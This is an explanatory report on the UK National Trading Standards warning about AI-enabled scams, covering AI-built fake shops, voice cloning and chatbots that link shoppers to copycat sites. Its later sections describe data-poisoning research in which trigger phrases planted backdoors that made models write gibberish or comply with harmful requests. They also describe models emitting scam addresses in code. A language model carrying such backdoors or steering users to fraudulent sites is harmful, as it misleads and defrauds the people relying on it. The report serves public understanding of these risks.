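# The UK National Trading Standards watchlist of AI-powered scams (September 2026)

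## The September 2026 warning and who issued it

In late September 2026, National Trading Standards (NTS), which runs national and regional consumer-protection enforcement in England and Wales, warned the public about fraud that relies on artificial intelligence. According to the BBC's report on the warning, fraudsters were using AI to build fake online shops, clone people's voices and make fake videos. NTS also published a watchlist, listing AI tools that scammers use and steps people can take to protect themselves.

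National Trading Standards (NTS) does not seem to have issued the watchlist as an ordinary press release. As of 20 November 2026, its announcements page, *News Articles*, had no item about it. The page's four items for September are all about court cases. The closest in date, from 25 September, concerns a Rotherham man who laundered more than £34,000 for rogue traders. NTS may have published the watchlist through Friends Against Scams, a public awareness programme that its Scams Team runs and that has its own website. It may also have issued the watchlist jointly with outside partners, as it has with some of its other AI material. Neither route is confirmed. The AI warnings that NTS issued earlier in 2026 are separate documents and do not show how the watchlist was worded.

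### Generative AI, deepfakes and voice cloning

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video after training on a very large number of existing examples. It includes chatbots that draft emails and programs that make photographs of handbags that do not exist. Such software can give a fraudster most of what a fake shop needs, without the need to impersonate any particular person. The Independent describes AI-made shops with realistic logos, product images and polished copy, which attract buyers with bargain prices and disappear once the payments have gone through.

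A factsheet by Friends Against Scams and its partner, the Deep Truth Project, defines a deepfake as an AI-made fake video, voice or photo of a real person, which can show them saying or doing things they never did. It notes that AI can also invent people. *How to spot and avoid AI scams*, from the consumer organisation Which?, has a narrower focus on deepfake videos, and its typical case is a celebrity who appears to promote a phoney investment scheme. The wider definition is probably more useful for a warning, since someone who thinks of deepfakes as doctored celebrity clips may not connect the word with a telephone call. Which? also points out that fraudsters can use deepfake videos to pass a company's verification checks and get into victims' accounts, in which case the victim may never see the fake.

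Voice cloning uses AI and a recording of a person to produce speech that sounds like them, including words they never said. A cloned voice is a type of deepfake as Friends Against Scams uses the term. According to the factsheet, a criminal needs a few seconds of speech from a video posted online.

### How NTS works

The board of National Trading Standards (NTS) consists of senior heads of local government trading standards from around England and Wales, with an independent chair, according to the closing notes of its *Poisoned AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. Lord Michael Bichard became chair in June 2022 and still held the post in October 2025. Central government funds the organisation.

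National Trading Standards' *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists funding totalling about £22.5 million. The Department for Business and Trade gave £13.25 million of this, for "serious and cross border consumer protection". Most of the rest was for narrow purposes: £3.09 million from HM Revenue and Customs for work on illicit tobacco, £2.4 million from the Food Standards Agency for the safety of animal feed, and £2.15 million from the health department for vapes. The only line in the table that mentions scams is £200,000 from the Home Office and the National Economic Crime Centre for support and research. NTS surely spends more than that on scams, and the Business and Trade grant presumably covers most of it. Still, the grants limit what NTS can do. When it scores a threat, it considers, among other things, whether its grant agreements allow it to spend money on the problem.

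Two NTS teams deal with most of the fraud that involves AI. One is the Scams Team, which first focused on older methods, mainly post and telephone calls. In 2016 NTS reported that action against scam mail had kept nearly 750,000 pieces out of the postal system in three months. In October 2016 the team launched Friends Against Scams, which reached a million members in 2022. NTS lists its 2026 warnings about cloned voices and about chatbots under this team.

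The eCrime Team, led by Mike Andrews, handles online trade. At the end of March 2026 it had seven active investigations, into goods that buyers paid for but never received, fake qualification certificates, and frauds linked to social media advertising. It also gets websites and social media accounts taken down. The team counted 125,321 takedowns and similar interventions in 2025-26, but 121,399 of them fell between July and September 2025, compared with 322 in the first three months of 2026. During the year it dealt with many shop websites that appeared to be AI-generated. The closed cases that National Trading Standards describes for the team are of older kinds, such as ticket touting, modified TV sticks, a modelling scam, and websites that overcharged drivers for road tolls, and none of the descriptions mentions AI.

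AI is not a separate priority for NTS either. National Trading Standards' *National Strategic Assessment* (2025), which informs its plans for 2026-27, ranks threats with a scoring method that several law enforcement bodies share. Scores above 60 count as high risk and scores from 30 to 60 as medium. Doorstep crime and lettings fraud both scored 69. Mass-marketing fraud, which covers scams sent to large numbers of people, scored 55, up from 43 the year before. AI comes under online crime, a theme that applies across all the threat headings.

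### Local services, the Chartered Institute and the police

News stories often use "trading standards" without specifying which body they mean. Local trading standards services are the council departments that enforce consumer law and bring many of the prosecutions. National Trading Standards (NTS) gets involved when a case crosses council boundaries or is too large for one council. For example, Hertfordshire's trading standards service investigated a wine investment fraud that cost 41 victims £6 million, with support from one of NTS's regional teams. The 15-week trial ended in convictions in August 2025. NTS also helps fund such cases. In March 2026 its tasking group set aside £3.6 million for 48 funding requests from around the country, most of them for cases already under way. This money matters because staffing in the local services remains low, as NTS acknowledges.

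The Chartered Trading Standards Institute (CTSI), a separate organisation, is the professional body for people who work in trading standards. It comments on NTS's warnings but does not issue them. When NTS warned about cloned voices in February 2026, The Independent's *How criminals are using AI to clone victims’ voices* quoted CTSI's chief executive, John Herriman, calling the scam an "alarming new twist in phone-based fraud". Scotland has its own national team, Trading Standards Scotland.

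The City of London Police runs Report Fraud, the national centre where victims report fraud and cyber crime. Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends* covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In October 2025, NTS had no direct access to victims' reports and called this "concerning". After a survey of trading standards staff that month, the NTS board decided to seek direct access to the police data and full use of it. In February 2026, NTS sent the City of London Police a questionnaire about connecting their systems. Further talks were due in the year from April 2026.

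NTS warnings are better evidence that a method is in use than of how common it is. NTS has good information about what reaches trading standards. Its intelligence database received 47,938 new entries in 2025-26, and the Citizens Advice consumer service recorded 304,058 complaints about possible breaches of the law. NTS also publishes survey findings. But someone who loses money to a cloned voice may well go to their bank or the police, and NTS would not necessarily hear of it.

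### What legal force a warning has

A public warning of this kind has no legal force. Ignoring the advice is not an offence, and the warning does not require banks, phone companies or online platforms to do anything or give victims a right to a refund.

NTS gets its legal force from the cases that it and the councils bring under ordinary statutes. In November 2026, for example, Bristol Crown Court sentenced a man to 15 months in custody for fraudulent trading, an offence under the Companies Act 2006. NTS lists the case under its regional investigation teams. Courts can also make confiscation orders, such as the £1.65 million order made in January 2026 against the main defendant in the modelling scam. He is still abroad and has yet to serve his prison sentence.

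NTS also sends warnings to particular businesses, which are more serious for the recipient. The eCrime Team wrote to a business behind a set of bogus "approved trader" websites, told it where the team believed it may have broken the law, and said it would consider taking the sites down if the business did not comply. NTS also issued 31 formal warning orders and financial penalties to estate and letting agents in 2025-26. The watchlist is not addressed to any particular business, and the people who build fake shops have no reason to take notice of it, so any effect it has must come from readers acting differently.

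NTS also has one way to act without the courts. In November 2025 it became a "trusted flagger" for Google, which lets it work quickly with the company to remove fake reviews and misleading adverts. The arrangement applies only to Google and is not a legal power.

### Earlier NTS statements on AI

In August 2025 the NTS Intelligence Team wrote a report on AI and shared it with trading standards services. It mainly covered the benefits and risks of AI use by law enforcement and the public sector, and it came with an AI-generated slideshow. Two months later, the strategic assessment included a single sentence on criminal uses of AI in its section on emerging issues. The sentence mentioned "sophisticated deep fakes, fraud bots, and complex cyber schemes" but gave no cases or figures.

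The public warnings began soon afterwards:

- **25 November 2025.** Just before Black Friday, National Trading Standards' *6.4 million UK shoppers scammed after clicking on a fake ad* dealt with fake adverts and the shops behind them. Andrews said that scams were becoming "ever more audacious thanks to the emergence of AI".
- **5 February 2026.** National Trading Standards' *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims’ voices cloned* reported that criminals were cloning people's voices to fake their consent to direct debits, the instructions that let a company collect payments from a bank account. The programme's website carried the same text, as Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for*.
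- **9 June 2026.** NTS and Ask Silver, a free scam-checking service, warned that criminals were "poisoning" AI chatbots so that they would recommend scam websites.
- **August 2026.** By 20 August the deepfake factsheet from Friends Against Scams and the Deep Truth Project was online.

NTS had mentioned fake shops, cloned voices and fake videos in its material before late September. According to the BBC, the new warning brought together threats that NTS had already raised one at a time, and the watchlist put tools and protective steps in one place.

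AI remained a small part of what NTS told the public over this period. Its news page has 26 items dated from 25 November 2025 to 6 November 2026. Three are the warnings of November, February and June. Nineteen report convictions or sentences, many for roofing and building fraud, and none of those nineteen summaries mentions AI. Court cases often lag years behind the crimes, so the absence of AI from them is little evidence of what fraudsters were doing in 2026. It does mean that NTS had few, if any, finished prosecutions involving the methods it was warning about.

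## Fake online shops built with AI

Reporters, councils and consumer groups have documented two kinds of fake online shop in Britain, ghost stores and copycat sites. They can examine these shops without waiting for a prosecution because the shops must be open to the public to make money. Buyers often cannot tell which kind they are dealing with until a parcel arrives or fails to arrive.

### Ghost stores and copycat sites

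A ghost store poses as a small local business and ships cheap goods from abroad. For the Which? article *The bogus boutiques ripping off shoppers*, Walsh tried in 2026 to order eight items from six suspect clothes shops. Four shops took her orders and delivered from China, in some cases after four weeks. None of the clothes matched their pictures or descriptions, and one "knitted" cardigan was plain polyester with a picture of knitting on it.

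A copycat site imitates a real retailer but does not deliver the goods. In *Swansea pensioner sent 15 tracking updates for a parcel*, Peters (2026) reports that a man ordered a garden storage unit from a site that copied the Keter brand. He received about 15 tracking updates, but the unit never arrived.

Taking money for goods the seller never intends to send is fraud by false representation, an offence under the Fraud Act 2006. The people behind ghost stores have a stronger defence because they did send something. Ivy Luna and Hudson Grace, two of the shops Walsh tried, told her they were legitimate businesses with partners abroad. The law that fits them best is probably the ban on misleading consumers in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which replaced similar regulations from 2008. The two offences can overlap, though, because a seller who invents a dead husband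 to sell stock has also made a false statement for gain, which a prosecutor could probably charge as fraud. Buyers can also get a full refund under the Consumer Rights Act for goods that do not match their description, as Which?'s *5 ways AI is being misused to fuel online shopping scams* points out.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates British advertising under a code that reflects the same unfair-practices law, has ruled against several ghost stores. One of them, Henry's Boots, ran a Facebook advert in November 2024 that showed a cobbler closing his workshop after three decades, next to a made-up newspaper with the headline "Henry's final farewell". The ASA understood that Henry was not a real person and that his pictures were AI-generated, but it based its ruling on the shop's claims. It had seen no evidence that the boots were handmade, that the business was closing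 or that the lifetime guarantee existed, and the site gave no address.

AI is absent from some of the other rulings. The ASA found that Luxelle-London had misled people by implying that it was in London, when the complainant understood it to be in China. Marble Muse called itself a "British brand" and gave a London address, which appeared to the ASA to be a home on a housing estate, but its customers had to send returns to a warehouse in Asia. Charmfay Shop advertised a chunky knitted jumper on YouTube in February 2026, and the ASA upheld a complaint that the real garment was not knitwear. None of the four sellers replied to the regulator, which could do little more than tell them not to run the adverts again in the same form. The advertising code treats misleading adverts the same way whether or not they involve AI.

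### From the advert to the return

Most buyers seem to find ghost stores through adverts on social media, especially Facebook. AI can write and illustrate the adverts, but sellers still have to pay platforms to show them. Walsh found that one shop, Avery & Rose, had run more than 2,500 sponsored adverts on Meta's platforms since July 2025, while a genuine boutique she used for comparison had run 170. Several of Avery & Rose's adverts announced a closing-down sale, one of them after "26 memorable years". Companies House, the official register of companies, had no record of the shop. People can also find copycat sites through search results or, as NTS warned in June 2026, through chatbot answers.

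Sellers can avoid the cost of an advert by using ordinary social media posts, which rely more on AI. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes seven accounts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. In their videos, which had hundreds of thousands of views, craftspeople who appeared to be AI-generated asked viewers to support their handmade goods. One account first showed a boy selling cardigans, then a man with a similar sad story selling inflatables. The same website sold both products.

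AI contributes most to the shop page. It can supply the product pictures, sales text, owners, shopfront and reviews, and some tools will produce a whole site, including the checkout, from a few prompts. One site that Walsh looked at, Marlow York, showed a traditional shop inside York's city walls with its name on the sign. Many of the sites claimed to have traded for ten years or more, but their page code showed that they were a few months old. They displayed ratings of 4.7 or 4.8 from thousands of customers, but the links to the reviews led nowhere.

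Other parts of the page do not depend on AI. Ivy Luna's countdown clock restarted every day, a trick any web designer could have built 20 years ago. Eleven of the 20 suspect sites in the Which? investigation used the same mainstream shop-building service, which many honest traders also use.

Some sellers praise their products on a separate website. In November 2025 National Trading Standards said that criminals were generating entire review sites, usually for products such as air fryers and vacuum cleaners, that rated a generic model above the big brands. The ASA has since examined an advert for one such site, which claimed to review five vacuum cleaners but offered links to buy only one of them, a generic model with a very high rating.

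AI cannot give a fake shop a way to take payment, so the seller needs an account with a card processor or another payment company. Banks sometimes notice suspicious payments. Walsh's bank flagged her order from Hudson Grace as a suspected scam, and a payment problem stopped her order from another shop. The transaction can also expose the seller. Emma, a buyer in the BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses*, realised that the clothes shop she was buying from was not in Bristol when Chinese characters appeared as her payment went through. Which? warns that criminals set up the worst of these shops to collect card details, so buyers may lose more than the price of their order.

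The sellers use dropshipping. They hold no stock and pass each order to a supplier, usually in China, who posts the goods to the customer. This is legal, and well-known retailers do it, but it becomes a problem when the seller has lied about the goods or about who is selling them. Walsh paid £200 for clothes that she could apparently have bought for less than £40 on online marketplaces. The seller has to pay for adverts out of the difference, so the profit on each order may be modest.

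When a customer wants to return something, the shop needs only email to stall them. Heather Harris, whose purchase prompted the Which? investigation, paid £120 for linen blouses from a boutique called Sylvia and Grace. She tried to cancel when the tracking showed that they were coming from China, but the shop refused. After the blouses arrived, it offered her a small refund if she kept them. Walsh told McKoy, in *The shopping sites that are misleading customers*, that the offers rose from 20% to 50% and then 80%. Harris turned them all down and paid £27 to post the blouses to China, where they got stuck in customs. They came back to her five months later. Her bank eventually refunded her because the shop never did.

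All the sites Walsh looked at promised 30-day returns, but none gave a returns address. Postage to China can easily use up most of the refund, so a poor offer starts to look reasonable. Justyne Gough, who spent £40 on a dress, learned that returning it would cost £20 and settled for a £20 refund.

### The British cases

Gough and Emma had both bought from Mabel & Daisy, one of two shops that the BBC exposed in October 2025. The other was C'est La Vie, which claimed that a couple called Eileen and Patrick had run it for 29 years in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter. Later adverts said that Patrick had died and Eileen was closing the business with 80% off. Buyers complained of "lumps of resin" and "plastic junk", and the returns address was in China, which contradicted the Birmingham story. Mark Lee, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, thought the pictures "a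 little bit too perfect and staged to be real", though he based this opinion on looking at the website, not on a forensic test.

Within hours of the BBC first contacting it, the shop said on its site that everything had sold out. It briefly changed its name to "Alice and Fred", then went back to the old one. The Associated Press (2026) reported on C'est La Vie sites that claimed to have premises in cities other than Birmingham, including New York and Dublin.

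The name also belonged to Deanna Newman, who sells jewellery as C'est la vie in Ontario, Canada. In the BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'*, she described a month of constant messages from angry strangers who wanted refunds. Some people sent condolences on the death of her husband. NTS has seen a worse version, in which the seller puts a previous customer's details on the contact page, so that one victim gets the other victims' complaints.

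Mabel & Daisy claimed to be a mother and daughter in Bristol but had an address in Hong Kong. According to Which?'s *Don't let fake AI images ruin your Christmas shopping*, its researchers searched the web for the founders' photograph and found it on the "about us" pages of five other shops, with different names and much the same story about making women feel confident. All the sites were only months old. The photograph alone cannot show whether one operator ran all the sites or several sellers copied each other, but it shows how little new work each extra shop requires.

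In May, North Yorkshire Council reported in *Increase in shoppers being duped by AI 'High Street' scams* (2026) that its trading standards officers were hearing from around 20 residents a month who had believed they were buying from genuine UK businesses. Some had lost their money entirely and others had received poor and possibly unsafe goods, so the council was probably seeing both kinds of shop. The officers showed how easy it is to fake a shop by using AI to generate an image of a row of shops in Scarborough. The council does not explain how its officers established that AI had made the images in the complaints, and it does not name any of the shops.

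The Cardiff case, which BBC Wales reported in July 2026, is harder to classify. Seren Cardiff Jewellery looked like a ghost store, with a local name, a closing-down sale and discounts of up to 80%. But two buyers, Lowri Ann and Finnley Idris, paid and received nothing, as they would have from a copycat site, according to Jeweller Magazine's *Ghost store scammers an increasingly sophisticated issue*. The site came down after the BBC contacted the company.

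AI's part in the Cardiff case is also less certain than the coverage suggests. *Jewelry Buyers Duped by AI Scam Website* (Jeffay, 2026) reports that one customer ran the shop's pictures through a reverse image search and found that they came from other websites, and copying photographs does not require AI. A detective inspector told the BBC that criminals use AI to build convincing sites, but he was describing a general trend, and he works for North Wales Police, which does not cover Cardiff. AI may well have produced the text or the site itself, but the published evidence does not establish this.

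In the most recent case, a member of a Which? scam-alert group was playing solitaire on an iPad when an advert appeared for a fake Marks and Spencer site. The site offered heavily discounted clothes in pictures that looked AI-generated. Ramsey (2026), in *Beware sneaky copycat shopping websites*, traced five of the pictures to a clothing website based in Hong Kong. The business name and address on the fake site led to 22 similar sites. Some of the complaints that Which? found described poor goods, partial refunds and returns to China, while others came from people who had received nothing. The same network may therefore be running both ghost stores and copycat sites, or it may be leaving some orders unfilled.

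### What the survey and complaint figures measure

In November 2025, NTS said that 6.4 million UK shoppers had lost money to a scam after buying through a fake online advert, the largest figure linked to these shops. The figure comes from a survey by the polling company Censuswide, which questioned a nationally representative sample of 2,001 adults between 1 and 7 October 2025. Of those who shop online, 14% said they had been scammed after buying something from an advert on a search engine or social media.

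NTS does not show how it got from 14% to 6.4 million, but the two figures imply a base of about 46 million online shoppers. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure would be roughly 5.7 to 7.1 million. The lack of a stated time period is a bigger problem. The figure may include a bad purchase from 2019, for example, so it can't be read as an annual total. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a scam.

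None of the 6.4 million can be attributed to AI on this evidence. The published results do not show whether AI was used in the adverts or the shops, and most respondents would have had no way of knowing. The only finding about AI that NTS reports is that two thirds of online shoppers worry about its use in scams.

Citizens Advice, the charity that runs the consumer helpline, received almost 18,000 complaints about clothes, shoes and accessories in 2025, up 21% on the year before, according to LBC's *AI contributes to spike in fashion sales complaints to Citizens Advice*. The charity linked the rise to AI, but its breakdown of the complaints gives only limited support for that. Faulty goods were the most common problem (18% of complaints), followed by late or failed deliveries (13%) and trouble returning unwanted goods (12%). Purchases in physical shops accounted for 2,569 complaints.

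About 1,400 complaints, or one in 13, involved a scam, while the total number of complaints rose by roughly 3,100. Even if all the scam complaints had been new in 2025 and involved AI, they would explain less than half of the increase. The true number of ghost-store cases could be higher, since someone who receives a poor-quality polyester cardigan may report it as faulty rather than as a scam. Hannah, whom Citizens Advice helped, paid £35 for a jacket from a company that claimed to be in Covent Garden. The jacket was the wrong colour and material, and the company wanted her to send it to China at her own expense. A case like hers could fit under at least three of the complaint headings.

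Purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive or are nothing like the advert, cost TSB's customers £2.3 million in 2026 up to mid-November, according to Ramsey, and the average loss on clothing was £175. These figures cover bank transfers, so they would exclude anyone who paid a ghost store by card, as Hannah did.

### What AI has changed

Shops like these predate the current AI tools. Gary Mortimer, a professor at Queensland University of Technology who has written about ghost stores in Australia, points to a 2015 classification of fraud that included businesses selling "worthless or non-existent products". On 22 November 2022, eight days before the release of ChatGPT, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Small Business Impersonation Scams Are on the Rise in New Hampshire* warned of fraudulent websites posing as small local firms.

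The case that AI has made fake shops cheaper and faster to build is strong. McCarty Carino (2026), in *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers*, explains that a fraudster used to have to learn web design or pay someone else, spend time building the site, and hope to take enough card numbers before somebody reported it. Now a few prompts can produce dozens of official-looking sites in a day. Charles Henderson of the security company Coalfire told her that it was "the same scam", only cheaper to run on a large scale. Nobody quoted compares the price of a fake shop before and after AI, but anyone who has used these tools can confirm the general point, and the Scarborough picture supports it on a small, local scale.

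The pictures have also improved. Walsh said in July 2026 that the shops had become much more convincing within about a year and no longer showed six-fingered people holding closing-down signs. Lee had made a similar point about hands in October 2025.

Evidence on how many of these shops exist is weaker. The security company Netcraft said in 2025 that it had identified 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands. It recognises them partly by traces that AI tools leave in a site's code, so it presumably misses operators who remove those traces. The figure is not specific to Britain, there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and Netcraft sells protection against such sites. The figure is good evidence that people are mass-producing copycat sites with AI, but it does not show how many of those sites would have existed without AI.

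Reports of possible scam adverts to the UK's advertising regulator, the ASA, rose in 2025, but the number of alerts it issued to online platforms fell slightly. The ASA's *A year in scams* gives 1,691 reports from the public and 177 alerts for 2024. Its update for 2025 gives 2,589 reports, a rise of 53%, and 169 alerts. These totals cover all scam adverts, including those for fake investments. More people may have learned where to report, or many of the extra reports may have concerned adverts that the ASA already knew about.

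AI has probably made the most difference by helping sellers replace shops that have a bad reputation. A ghost store can trade only until the one-star reviews pile up, and C'est La Vie and Mabel & Daisy had more than 500 between them. The ASA's *Buyer beware*, a warning from September 2025, notes that some operators then take their sites down and set up again under a new name. Hudson Grace had become Hudson Claye by the time Which? published its findings. The seller still has to find customers, take payments and post parcels, and AI has done little to reduce those costs. But a new name, family story and shopfront now cost next to nothing, so bad reviews are much less likely to put the seller out of business.

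## Chatbots that recommend copycat shops

In June 2026, National Trading Standards warned that chatbots were sending shoppers in Britain to copycat shops. A chatbot's links can bring a fake shop visitors without the shop paying for adverts, and these visitors have often just asked where to buy a particular brand.

### The warning from NTS and Ask Silver

National Trading Standards issued the warning with Ask Silver, which runs an AI checker that gives users advice on screenshots of suspicious adverts or messages. Ask Silver's co-founder, Alex Somervell, said it had come across the problem through the thousands of British consumers who use the checker.

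NTS listed five fake addresses. Four imitated Russell & Bromley, which sells shoes and handbags, and one imitated the home furnishings chain Dunelm. Three of the Russell & Bromley addresses added a word or two, such as "London", to the retailer's name, and the Dunelm address misspelled "Dunelm".

The warning refers to "Chat GPT and other large language models", the type of software behind chatbots, but all the examples Ask Silver gave the press came from ChatGPT. According to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026), Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. ChatGPT suggested products, with prices and links to sources. Some of the links led to copycat sites with discounts of up to 80%. Ask Silver also found a fake Dunelm site among ChatGPT's sources.

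Russell & Bromley may have been unusually easy to imitate. It went into administration in January 2026 and Next bought it. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that scammers were exploiting the confusion. A shopper who had heard about the collapse might well expect a clearance sale at an unfamiliar web address. This would not explain the Dunelm site, since Dunelm was trading as usual.

NTS said that AI recommendations were bringing the sites "hundreds of visitors per day". It did not explain how the visitors were counted, or whether the number was for each site or all of them combined. A website's operators can see how many visitors arrive from a chatbot, but Ask Silver presumably could not, so the number may be an estimate based on outside traffic data, which can be very rough for small sites. NTS did not say how many of the visitors bought anything or how much they lost.

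Ask Silver, which supplied the data, also had an interest in the warning, which recommends its checker along with one from Get Safe Online. The checker is free, but Ask Silver still benefits from the publicity. There is little reason to doubt that the fake sites existed, because Next said it had been working to get them taken down and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it had removed them from its search index. There is no similar support for the visitor numbers or for Somervell's suggestion that the cases "may be just the tip of the iceberg".

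Dunelm told customers to use only its official website or app, and said it gets fraudulent sites removed as quickly as it can. OpenAI gave a fuller statement to the American technology site Tom's Guide, whose reporter had lost money to a fake shop. In *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, the company acknowledged "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results and said it was improving its safeguards.

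### Training and live search

A false web address can get into a chatbot's answer through the model's training or through a live search of the web.

A developer trains a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. Those numbers then stay the same until the developer trains the model again. If the text repeatedly pairs a shop's name with a false address, the model may reproduce that address when someone asks about the shop. Planting text for this purpose is called data poisoning.

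With live search, a fake shop that opened last week can appear in a chatbot's answer today, even if the model has learned nothing about it. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which the software breaks a question into smaller searches, retrieves pages, selects some of them, and has the model write a summary with links. Fraudsters can try to manipulate the results, as they have long done with ordinary search engines, but a convincing copy of a shop may also turn up without any special effort.

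The two problems need different remedies. A search company can delete an address from its index, and the chatbot will then stop finding it there. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scam2Prompt* that a developer cannot do the same with something a model has learned. The learned material can persist after the original page has disappeared, and later models may learn it too if it remains in the training data.

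National Trading Standards made a more specific claim about poisoning than Ask Silver did, and made it with more confidence. Jones, of Ask Silver, said it was possible that the model behind ChatGPT had been "poisoned", using the word to mean malicious content in any information that AI systems may draw from, which could include live search results. National Trading Standards stated as fact that criminals were poisoning AI models, and defined poisoning as putting malicious documents into their training data.

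### The study behind the poisoning claim

NTS cites *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) as evidence. The researchers came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They investigated whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training text or only a certain number of documents. Earlier studies had assumed a percentage, but even 0.1% of a large model's training text would be an impractical amount to plant.

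The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models got proportionally more text, up to about 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

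Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone enters the trigger. Here, the intended behaviour was writing gibberish. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

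Souly and colleagues got similar results with other behaviours. They trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. More training on clean text gradually weakened this effect. They also planted poisoned examples during fine-tuning, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a helpful assistant, and got models to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

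These are strong results, and NTS was right that poisoning may be easier than people had thought. But it went too far in saying that a small number of documents can poison "even the biggest" models. A model with 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial chatbot. The pattern across the four sizes makes it plausible that larger models are vulnerable too, but the researchers did not test them. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through, and they write that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks".

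Sending shoppers to a copycat site is also very different from making a model produce gibberish. A poisoned model would have to give one particular web address in response to an ordinary question. The retailer's name could perhaps act as the trigger, but it also appears on many honest pages, which would teach the model the real address. The study did not test anything like this, and it leaves open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. It shows that data poisoning is a real risk, but it does very little to explain how the fake Russell & Bromley sites got into ChatGPT's answers.

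### Why live search is the likelier explanation

The fake shops appeared in ChatGPT's answers as linked sources, which suggests that the software found them by searching. OpenAI's remedy is consistent with this, because removing sites from a search index would not affect addresses the model had learned in training. OpenAI has not published a technical account of the cases, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

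The timing also supports this. If the Russell & Bromley copies went up after the company collapsed in January, as Jones's explanation implies, they were at most a few months old when Ask Silver found them. That is very recent for training data. For example, the four models that Chen and colleagues first audited in 2025 were all trained on text from before August 2024.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* concludes that chatbots' wrong links increasingly come from current web data. When the company tested chatbots without web search in 2025, 34% of the sites they gave did not belong to the right brand, but most of these were unclaimed or inactive addresses that the models had made up. In June 2026 it tested tools that search the web and found links to working sites controlled by attackers. In February of that year, a journalist had got several AI search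 tools to repeat an invented claim from his own website that he was an outstanding hot dog eater.

NTS said that criminals were acting "so that" AI models would pick up the sites, but it published no evidence of this intention. Live search could have led ChatGPT to the sites without anyone trying to manipulate it.

The best evidence that training can also cause models to give out scam addresses comes from a study of computer code by Chen and colleagues. They used AI to write ordinary programming requests related to the content of known scam websites, then gave the requests to four models without web search. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious web address. The requests contained no trigger phrase, and the models had apparently picked up the addresses from web text in their training data.

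The researchers then collected 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven models released in 2025. The failure rates ranged from 12.9% to 47.3%. These rates are high partly because of how the researchers selected the requests, so they do not estimate what a typical programmer would encounter. Still, in November 2024 a man lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a program from ChatGPT that sent his private key to a scam address.

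A similar process could in principle affect shops, especially small ones with few genuine pages about them. But the study tested no shopping questions, and its scam databases mostly listed sites that target cryptocurrency users.

### How often AI search returns fraudulent sites

In its June 2026 test, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers. About 50 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained malicious links, which made up 0.28% of all the links. Perplexity returned the most malicious links. In one 2026 case, an AI search tool recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store.

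Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, found much higher rates in a September study. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad, and what regional websites they had. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and only 9% warned against it.

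Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, and about 9% contained a risky site. Combined with the 57%, this means roughly one answer in 20 recommended such a site. Questions about international delivery and regional sites had the highest rate of risky sites, at 16%. Some answers named regional shops for brands that had none, and Perplexity called an unconnected site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. The rate for well-known brands was about half that for smaller ones.

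Podqi's definition of "risky" probably explains much of the difference from Netcraft's results. It covered shops that impersonated brands, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses, which are harmless unless a fraudster takes them over. Podqi also counted answers that mentioned a site only to warn against it. Netcraft asked about some of the world's largest banks and retailers, while Podqi included small brands, whose genuine sites may be harder to find. Podqi, like Netcraft, has a commercial reason to look for the problem, though that does not make its counts wrong.

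The rate in Podqi's study fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within the same month. One month is too short to establish a trend, but the drop shows how quickly these figures can go out of date. Google and OpenAI told reporters they were still improving their accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and said no system is perfectly accurate.

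Ordinary search engines return fraudulent sites too. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries on six AI search tools and on Google and Bing, and found that the AI tools did no better on security, even though they gave only about four links per answer, compared with ten on a page of ordinary search results. The AI tools also tended to cite less popular websites. Most of the queries came from trending topics in the United States, such as entertainment and sport, so the comparison may not hold for shopping.

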